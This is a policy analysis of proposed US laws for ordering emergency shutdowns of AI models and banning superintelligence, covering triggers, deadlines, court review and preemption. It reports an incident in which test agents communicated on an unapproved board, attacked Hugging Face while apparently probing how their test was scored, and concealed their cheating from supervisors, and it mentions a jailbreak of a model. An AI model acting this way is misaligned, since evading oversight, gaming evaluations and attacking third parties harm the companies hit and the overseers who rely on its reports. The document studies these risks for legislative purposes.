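The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and would act through the department's cybersecurity agency, which lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. There are four kinds of covered incident:

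- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

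The trigger is much easier to satisfy than it first appears, provided the fault lies with the system's own behaviour, because only the second kind of incident requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, which is a common annoyance. The main protection against a shutdown over a trivial incident is the requirement that the order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

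The definition works less well when the danger comes from a user. Suppose someone persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the company learns of it before anybody is hurt. The chatbot has not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything, and the goal was the user's. For the same reason, the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 restrictions in June might not have met the definition. Officials could argue that the developer never intended the chatbot to help, but they would be stretching a definition meant for systems that act on their own.

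The bill does not mention training. It also does not define "shut down", and its list of actions the Secretary may order is illustrative, so an order could probably stop a developer from training the same system further. It is less clear whether an order could cover a model that the developer had never offered to anyone.

An order would have no time limit. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would automatically fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A company that fixed the fault in the fourth month, after both deadlines had passed, would have no formal way to get the order lifted. Canada's AIDA also lacked one.

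The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, which is severe for a company that barely meets the revenue test. A developer with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day, so it could be better off ignoring the order and paying the fine. A stronger remedy would be for the Attorney General to ask a court to compel the shutdown.

Another clause excuses a "technical defect that results in a violation" if the developer corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose switch failed when officials ordered an emergency shutdown could argue that it had 30 days to repair the switch.

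### The FRONTIER Act's test for danger

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mainly a disclosure and auditing law, with its emergency power in section 8. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors, and the largest would also undergo assessments by licensed private organisations. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the incident reports and oversee those organisations.

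That section applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue, so it would cover a well-funded start-up. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

The Commerce Secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill builds up this term in layers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

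- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself need not be close. If a model today creates a material chance of a mass poisoning in three years, the Secretary could say that the risk is already present. Canada's 2023 amendments would have required the minister to show that the harm itself was imminent. The bill's looser wording helps officials who have only a worrying test result. It also makes "material" the main limit on what qualifies, and the bill sets no probability threshold for that term.

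The bill leaves some doubt about how early in training the power would begin. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could argue that a model at 8 × 10²⁵ does not yet qualify. The definition also requires the model to be available or in use in commerce. The government would answer that the bill expressly covers development and developers who have only started training, and that this coverage would make little sense if officials had to wait for a finished product. A court would probably agree with the government, but a developer could use the ambiguity to gain time.

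The drafters took more care to prevent evasion. An order would automatically extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This addresses a concern Harshvardhan Pandit raised about the European power, that a developer could claim to have switched to a different model. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer carry on, which could include a data centre owner.

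The Secretary could restrict only part of the work, for example by forbidding staff to give a model internet access while they test it. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so. Once those conditions were met, the Secretary would have to rescind the order.

Before making a finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. This safeguard depends on the official it is supposed to restrain, because Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods.

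### Forty-five days without a court

The Secretary could start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary decided in writing that there was no time. The dates below assume that the Secretary served a provisional order on 21 July 2026, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and took all the time allowed.

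| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 July | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | 24 July | Last day to notify Congress |
| 10 | 31 July | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | 30 August | Last day to rule on a request made on day 10 |
| 45 | 4 September | The provisional order lapses unless a final order replaces it |
| 135 | 3 December | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
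| 225 | 3 March 2027 | The first renewal ends, and another can begin |

A developer could shorten a provisional order slightly by applying sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing. If the developer applied on day 1, the Secretary would have to rule by day 31, and the order would end by day 38 unless a final order followed.

The Secretary would have a good reason to meet the deadline, since a final order cannot come before the hearing ruling. But the Secretary would also choose the hearing officer. The Secretary would have to show that the order rested on "adequate evidence," a phrase the bill does not define, and let the developer see all the information behind the order. The disclosure requirement is valuable, since Anthropic got no chance to respond before its supply-chain designation.

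Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had been issued. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no judge would ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. The public might not hear of it either, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same work without materially different facts. Even so, a single order could last long enough to extract commitments from a developer. The Fable 5 restrictions were long enough to extract them from Anthropic, and they lasted only about 18 days.

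The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for criticising the government would be challenging one order rather than section 8 itself. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear the case anyway, but the wording leaves room to dispute whether they can.

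After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court would have to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible, though the bill gives no deadline for a decision. The court could set aside an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. This is an ordinary standard for judging official decisions, and it would give developers far more court review than Anthropic could have obtained against the June export controls.

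Congress would have almost no say over how long the orders lasted. The Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days for ever, with a fresh written finding each time but no vote. The 2010 internet bill would have required a joint resolution to continue its emergency measures beyond a few months. The two AI bills compare as follows:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
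| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What officials can order | Proportionate action, including a shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Court review | Within 60 days of the order | After a final order, apart from some constitutional claims |
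| Notice to Congress | A report, with no deadline | Within 3 days |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison if wilful |

### A power that would bind the President

The most unusual part of the FRONTIER Act is its exclusivity clause, which would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could sue to block any action that violated the clause.

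This would settle much of the uncertainty about IEEPA and the Defense Production Act. A president who used either statute to halt a training run for that reason would be defying Congress, and under Justice Jackson's framework, presidential power is weakest in that situation. Developers would know which procedure applied, and officials could not avoid a hearing by choosing an older statute.

Whether the clause applies, though, depends on the reason officials give. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that restricting Fable 5 because people might use it for hacking amounted to claiming a catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could have replied that it was keeping controlled technology from foreigners, or that it feared damage well short of $1 billion. Either answer might have kept the export controls outside the clause. Officials would then have an incentive to understate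 dangers, because the older laws give developers fewer safeguards.

The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to section 8, so Homeland Security could not use it against a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though it could still use it for lesser incidents. Adding one sentence to either bill would fix this.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

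The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

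The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during such a test, an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and that the model was unreleased. On a strict reading, the bill would not have covered the incident that drew attention to it.

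Homeland Security could make two replies. First, the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. Second, the definition of a covered system depends on the cost of computing and does not itself require a release, so OpenAI's other products might be enough to bring the company under the law. Both replies have some merit, but OpenAI could point to the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which does not mention control. The sponsors could remove the doubt by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test.

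If the bill did apply, the breach would probably count as a loss of control, since nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack a real company. No deaths or damage near $100 million were reported. The order would have come late, because OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report an incident it discovered on 20 July, when it was already containing the agents. Officials could still have stopped similar tests elsewhere in the company.

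The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exclusion for testing, and it expressly covers development and internal use. The harm threshold would have been the difficulty, because nothing public suggests that the breach came close to causing 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in lost property. But the power depends on the risk of such harm, so the Secretary would not have had to show that the breach caused it. Officials could have argued that agents able to break into one company could break into a hospital network or a bank next.

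OpenAI would have answered that its agents were seeking information about a test, and that the risk ended once it contained them. It might also have disputed how to measure damage against the billion-dollar threshold. The bill counts damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, but excludes falls in share prices. Much of the cost of a cyberattack is business lost while systems are down, and it is unclear whether lost business counts as property. An attack as expensive as the one on Jaguar Land Rover might therefore fall below the threshold, although it would easily exceed the Kill Switch Act's figure, which covers economic damage generally.

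A provisional order in the last week of July would probably have been lawful if the Secretary had evidence that other agents had similar abilities and weak controls. A final order in September would have been much harder to justify on the July attack alone.

### Whether an order would stop anything

Both bills rely on developers being able to carry out the orders they receive. This is reasonable for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, as Anthropic showed in June when it took two models offline within hours. That ability is least certain in the cases that worry people most, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, which is the first incident on the Kill Switch Act's list. The government would respond to such an incident by ordering the same developer to try again to shut the system down.

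A switch outside the model's reach would help, because somebody can cut the power to a data centre whatever the software does. But the Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary give orders only to the company that operates the system. Unlike California's SB 1047, it places no duty on a separate company that owns the machines. The FRONTIER Act could apply to a data centre owner who knowingly helped a developer defy an order. That is useful when a developer refuses to comply, but it doesn't require the owner to have a switch ready.

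Orders also could not reach stolen or downloaded copies of a model. Foreign developers could ignore an American order about work done abroad, and cheaply trained models such as DeepSeek's R1 would fall below both bills' thresholds.

Supporters can reasonably reply that no safety measure works in every case, and that most commercial use of the leading models still runs through a few companies' servers. Stopping those servers would end an attack that depended on them, but it would also disrupt every customer who relied on the same model. The Kill Switch Act would at least have Homeland Security plan for that disruption. The 2010 internet bill would have protected companies from lawsuits by customers they cut off. Neither AI bill's emergency provisions give developers that protection, and a company that fears such lawsuits may resist an order for longer.

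How quickly officials can issue an order depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. The agents finished attacking Hugging Face a week before OpenAI traced the attack to them. Officials could not have sent an order during that week because they would not have known whom to send it to.

Some supporters wanted the government to be able to step in earlier. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI models, praised the FRONTIER Act the day it was introduced, but asked for tools to make companies fix weaknesses before "a catastrophe is imminent". Without them, an official who finds a serious flaw in a developer's safeguards can rely on routine audits and penalties or declare an emergency, with little in between.

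### Were the bills a hasty reaction?

Both bills look like a response to the breach because of their timing, and Lieu's office circulated an article whose headline presented his bill that way. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The documents suggest that the sponsors had already written the Kill Switch Act and used news of the breach to introduce it. The bill's text is stamped 13 July, the last day of the attack. At that point Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. The bill is poorly suited to the breach because the sponsors had only two days to change it between OpenAI's disclosure and the bill's introduction.

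The FRONTIER Act had a longer public history. On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and requested comments. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that the draft already defined catastrophic risk by the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion. The draft would have imposed audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day.

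It is less clear how long people outside Congress had to consider the emergency power. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists many of the draft's provisions but no power to halt a model, so Section 8 may have been new to the public on 23 July. Four months later, people were still arguing about the bill, though mostly about a different section, which makes the charge of haste less fair than if Congress had passed it quickly.

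### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have blocked states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said one California law on training data and part of another on watermarks would lose effect, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

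Two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the draft. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, criticised its treatment of state laws. Hendrix reports that Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI safety bill had failed after the White House opposed it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of preemption.

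Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills to suit the committees that would handle them. The FRONTIER Act kept the draft's safety rules and narrowed its preemption of state law. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. It would not affect state laws on children's safety, consumer protection and the use of AI by businesses.

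The narrower ban, in section 9 as introduced, would last until Congress repealed it. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia was still objecting to a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies more strongly to a ban with no end date.

Section 9's list does not include shutdown requirements, and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. A state could therefore argue that it was free to pass a bill like SB 1047 and let a court order a model's shutdown. But section 9 would prevent that state from requiring the incident reports it would use to decide when to act. Developers would also argue that a state shutdown law conflicted with the federal one, and they might win.

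The industry's case for one national rule is partly about cost. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at the same debate that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small companies. That concern applies to many AI laws but much less to this one, which exempts every company that has not trained an enormous model. His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about productivity.

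Trahan changed her position on 19 November, when she published an outline of a new version that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one, so that Congress would set a minimum standard. The new version would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department (Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026)). The power to order corrections is close to what Fathom had asked for. If it works, officials might need the emergency power less often, because they could have a weakness corrected before it became one of the catastrophic risks in section 8.

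By the end of November, Trahan had not released bill text for the outline. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He is the FRONTIER Act's main Republican supporter, and without him companies would lose the single rulebook that had made new federal duties easier to accept.

### After the midterm elections

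Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Ending debate on a Senate bill normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than they have.

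On 9 November, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, a leadership post he takes up in January. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, he will have to introduce it again.

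In September, Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the House could vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In July, the Science Committee had cleared eleven bills from the June draft, but not the safety rules. Coverage from late November does not mention a hearing on either shutdown power, so no committee seems to have questioned a witness in public about who should be able to stop a model or on what evidence.

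In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make data centres disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and would tie their tax benefits to efficiency. The bill responds to what many voters dislike about AI, but Crowell & Moring's summary describes no power over the models run there.

The new Congress may organise its work on AI differently. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. Moran is one of its three chairs. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, reminiscent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. But on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel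 on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would go further than either July bill. It would require AI companies to renew a federal charter every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. Federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, and companies would have a strong reason to obey because they would need their charters renewed.

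The Kill Switch Act may be more likely than the FRONTIER Act to become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some sign that kill switches could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, though he says the evidence is unclear. In September, Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", but the bill would give his own Homeland Security Secretary a new power without reducing Trump's powers. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would restrict what he could do under existing law, giving him another reason to veto that bill.

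Many Democrats have promised to investigate how the administration has treated AI companies and chip exports. But passing the Kill Switch Act as written would give that same administration the power to shut down a developer's products with no time limit. Congress could end an order only by passing another law.

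## Moratoria and bans on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would halt every large training run in the United States and permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human ability in most fields. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would stop one developer at a time. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the ban on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version the next day.

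### Three ways to write a halt

A legislature can write a halt on AI development that takes effect only when a trigger is met. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work this way. The Center for AI Policy's model bill was more automatic, requiring a developer to stop training if a benchmark score was high enough. S. 2938, the testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, includes a trigger but does not impose a halt. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the Energy Department would only have to send Congress proposals for use if superintelligence seemed likely.

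The second design is a moratorium that starts when the law takes effect and ends when a condition is met. California passed one for nuclear power in 1976. It bars new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of the waste permanently. The commission has never made that finding, so the moratorium is still in force after about fifty years.

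The third design is a prohibition, which has no built-in end. Campaigners sometimes use the word for a halt that does have one, which is a moratorium. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others asked for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted their statement in a draft bill.

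| | What legislators decide | What officials decide | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt that starts on a trigger | The trigger and what must stop | Usually, whether the trigger has been met | Work continues |
| Halt that ends on a condition | Who must stop, and what would end the halt | Whether the condition has been met | Work stays stopped |
| Prohibition | What is forbidden | Which systems fit the definition | The ban stands, but nobody enforces it |

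Sanders and Casar proposed a moratorium on today's largest models and a prohibition on superintelligence. A moratorium risks keeping harmless work illegal because an agency is slow, while a power that officials must trigger carries the risk that they will hesitate while a dangerous model is running.

### The pause

The House bill would pause work on any "advanced" system, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and the same as the EU AI Act's, although exceeding it in the EU only brings extra duties.

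A run of that size is no longer unusual. At the speeds and prices used earlier for an Nvidia H100, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Ten thousand chips could finish it in a month. The pause would therefore cover well-funded start-ups as well as the few companies that worry the sponsors.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and models already on sale could apparently stay on sale, but only unchanged. Read literally, the ban on modification would stop a university from fine-tuning a large model it had downloaded. It would also prevent a developer from retraining a released model to close a jailbreak like the one that worried officials about Fable 5, so an exemption for safety fixes would be sensible.

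According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the proposed AI pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Full staffing is a strange condition to put in a statute, because large departments almost always have vacancies. The Senate could also prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. It did not confirm the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until July 2013, three years after Congress created the bureau.

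A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by quickly appointing people who would issue weak rules and declare the job done. His secretary, who would adjust the compute threshold every year, could presumably raise it until few models remained above it. Although Congress would start the halt, whoever controlled the new department would greatly influence how long it lasted.

After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Altman suggested this kind of licensing in 2023, but under this proposal the licensing agency would be a cabinet department.

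The department would also have an emergency power to order a potentially dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Public discussion of the bill has mostly concerned the ban and the prison terms, although this is the power officials would be most likely to use in a crisis.

### A hard case for the definition

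Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that could easily be modified to do so. The release that accompanied the bill, which Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A model that only matches human performance would have met the first definition but would not meet the second.

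Suppose a developer has a model that beats specialists in law, medicine, mathematics and programming, but misreads railway timetables, confuses the characters in a long family story and cannot plan a week's meals on a budget. Officials test it on 60 tasks in ten domains. It wins all 40 tasks in its four strong domains and loses the other 20.

The model has beaten people at two-thirds of the tasks but in only four of the ten domains. By Stan's account, the bill covers a system that is better in most domains "or tasks", so the task count alone would make the model illegal. It would be legal if the bill counted only domains. Under either test, the result depends heavily on who chose the tasks and how they grouped them.

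The scope of a ban also depends on which humans the model is compared with. A good chatbot already outperforms the average adult in most school subjects, so a comparison with average people might make some existing products illegal. If the comparison is with the best specialist in every field, a model could become very dangerous long before it counted as superintelligent.

The second part of the definition covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, regardless of how broad its abilities are. This is closer to what people fear. The ability is impossible to test directly, so officials would have to infer it from narrower results, such as success at hacking or evading a shutdown. The model in the example might not meet this part of the definition because of its lapses, since a system that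 can't follow a timetable would struggle to carry out a coup. But those lapses probably won't last, because developers fix such weaknesses.

The bill deals with the problem partly by listing "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Officials can test for these more easily than for superintelligence. But accounts differ on what happens if a system tests positive. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on systems with such characteristics, while Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for.

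If Casar's description is right, the list would matter more than the headline ban, because it may already cover some existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A prosecutor could easily argue that this was deceiving humans.

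### Prison and dissolution

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide reports that the prison penalty would apply to some company decision-makers and to people acting outside a company. This suggests that ordinary employees would mostly risk the lighter penalty, a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It is lower than the 25-year minimum that has applied since 2004 to making an atomic weapon without authority. But the nuclear offence requires a person to act knowingly. Recklessness is a lower bar, and usually means ignoring a substantial risk that one is aware of. An engineer knows whether she is building a bomb, but the head of an AI laboratory may not know whether next month's model will be better than people in six domains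 or four.

American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, and a defendant would certainly make that argument here. The sponsors could strengthen the bill by requiring the department to publish its tests in advance and limiting prosecution to people who went ahead after failing them. The pause is less vulnerable to this challenge because a developer can calculate whether a run will exceed 10²⁵ operations.

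The sponsors call the bill's penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The government could also take intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. These penalties are far more severe than the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day, but officials might hesitate to use them against a company whose models ran half the country's customer service, and a penalty that seems too drastic to impose can deter less than a large fine.

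### China and other objections

The most common objection to a moratorium or ban is that a country that stops alone gives up its lead. President Trump made this argument to the United Nations the day before Sanders introduced his bill, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was far ahead of China.

Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. His reply addresses the argument that companies should regulate themselves, but not the concern that a laboratory in Beijing could continue development during an American pause.

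A better reply is that the bill would make the ban part of American foreign policy. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, and the government would use export controls to slow development elsewhere. Supporters can also argue that finishing first has no value if nobody can control the result. This argument persuades people who think loss of control is likely, but those who think it unlikely and fear a Chinese military advantage more have little reason to accept it, however well the bill is drafted.

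Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would also pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Congress could write that condition into law, so that an American halt would start when the President certified that China had begun one that inspectors could verify. Sanders, who wants to stop now, would probably regard this as no halt at all, because the start date would depend on a president and a foreign government.

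Enforcement would be manageable at first, because running ten thousand specialised chips for a month uses a lot of electricity and hundreds of people know what the chips are being used for. It would become harder as developers learned to do more with less computation. DeepSeek trained R1's underlying model with about a third of the computation in the bill's threshold, and a company barred from large runs would have a strong incentive to improve small ones. The yearly adjustment could lower the threshold in response, but it would then cover more and more ordinary research.

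The bill also divides people who worry about the same dangers. An OpenAI safety researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, and a Google DeepMind engineer, Swante Scholz, endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The FRONTIER Act is the obvious alternative for people who share his view, because it could stop a training run that the bill would ban, but only if officials found that run dangerous.

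### Data centres

Sanders had already tried to slow the industry by introducing S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined him in announcing it. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". It would also forbid upgrades to existing AI data centres and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

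Under that bill, Congress would keep control over when the moratorium ends, because only a new law could lift it. But the moratorium could outlast its support. A presidential veto could keep it in place even if majorities in both chambers agreed on a safety law.

The moratorium on data centre construction would restrict dangerous AI only indirectly. A developer could keep training on the chips it already had, including at the Texas data centre in the earlier example. The moratorium would constrain the developer only when it needed more computing power than existing buildings could provide. It would also delay new capacity for ordinary uses such as medical imaging. Its advantage is that inspectors could easily detect violations, because building sites are visible from the road.

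State legislators have proposed construction halts of their own, mainly because of the local effects of data centres. A New York bill introduced in February 2026 would have stopped permits for new data centres for at least three years. That April, Maine's legislature passed a temporary halt on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. States have fairly strong legal grounds for such halts. When the Supreme Court upheld California's nuclear moratorium in 1983, it accepted that a state could block plants for economic reasons even though the federal government controlled nuclear safety.

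Local voters passed about 33 measures restricting data centres in November, out of roughly 45 data-centre measures on the ballot, according to a Tom's Hardware count cited in Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

Those votes do not show support for halting AI research. A county that refuses a data centre has decided only about its own land, power and water, and the developer can build in another county and train the same model there. People's views on data centres can also differ from their views on AI. A resident who uses a chatbot every day may not want a substation behind her house, while someone terrified of superintelligence may welcome the tax revenue. The opponents are politically mixed too. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both oppose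 data centres, though they agree on little else.

The votes show that many people will make sacrifices to restrain the industry when the harm is near where they live. A member of Congress could reasonably take that as permission to regulate where data centres are built and who pays for their power. The votes don't show consent to a halt on training, because voters weren't asked about one.

### What polls have asked

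In polls, public support for a pause on AI development depends on how the question is worded. Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause on certain kinds of AI development and 25 per cent would oppose one. YouGov's polls that month framed the question differently and found 58 to 61 per cent support.

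The Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording deserves some suspicion. The 64 per cent also combines people who oppose development permanently with people who would accept it once it was proven safe and controllable. The Sanders-Casar prohibition has no such condition.

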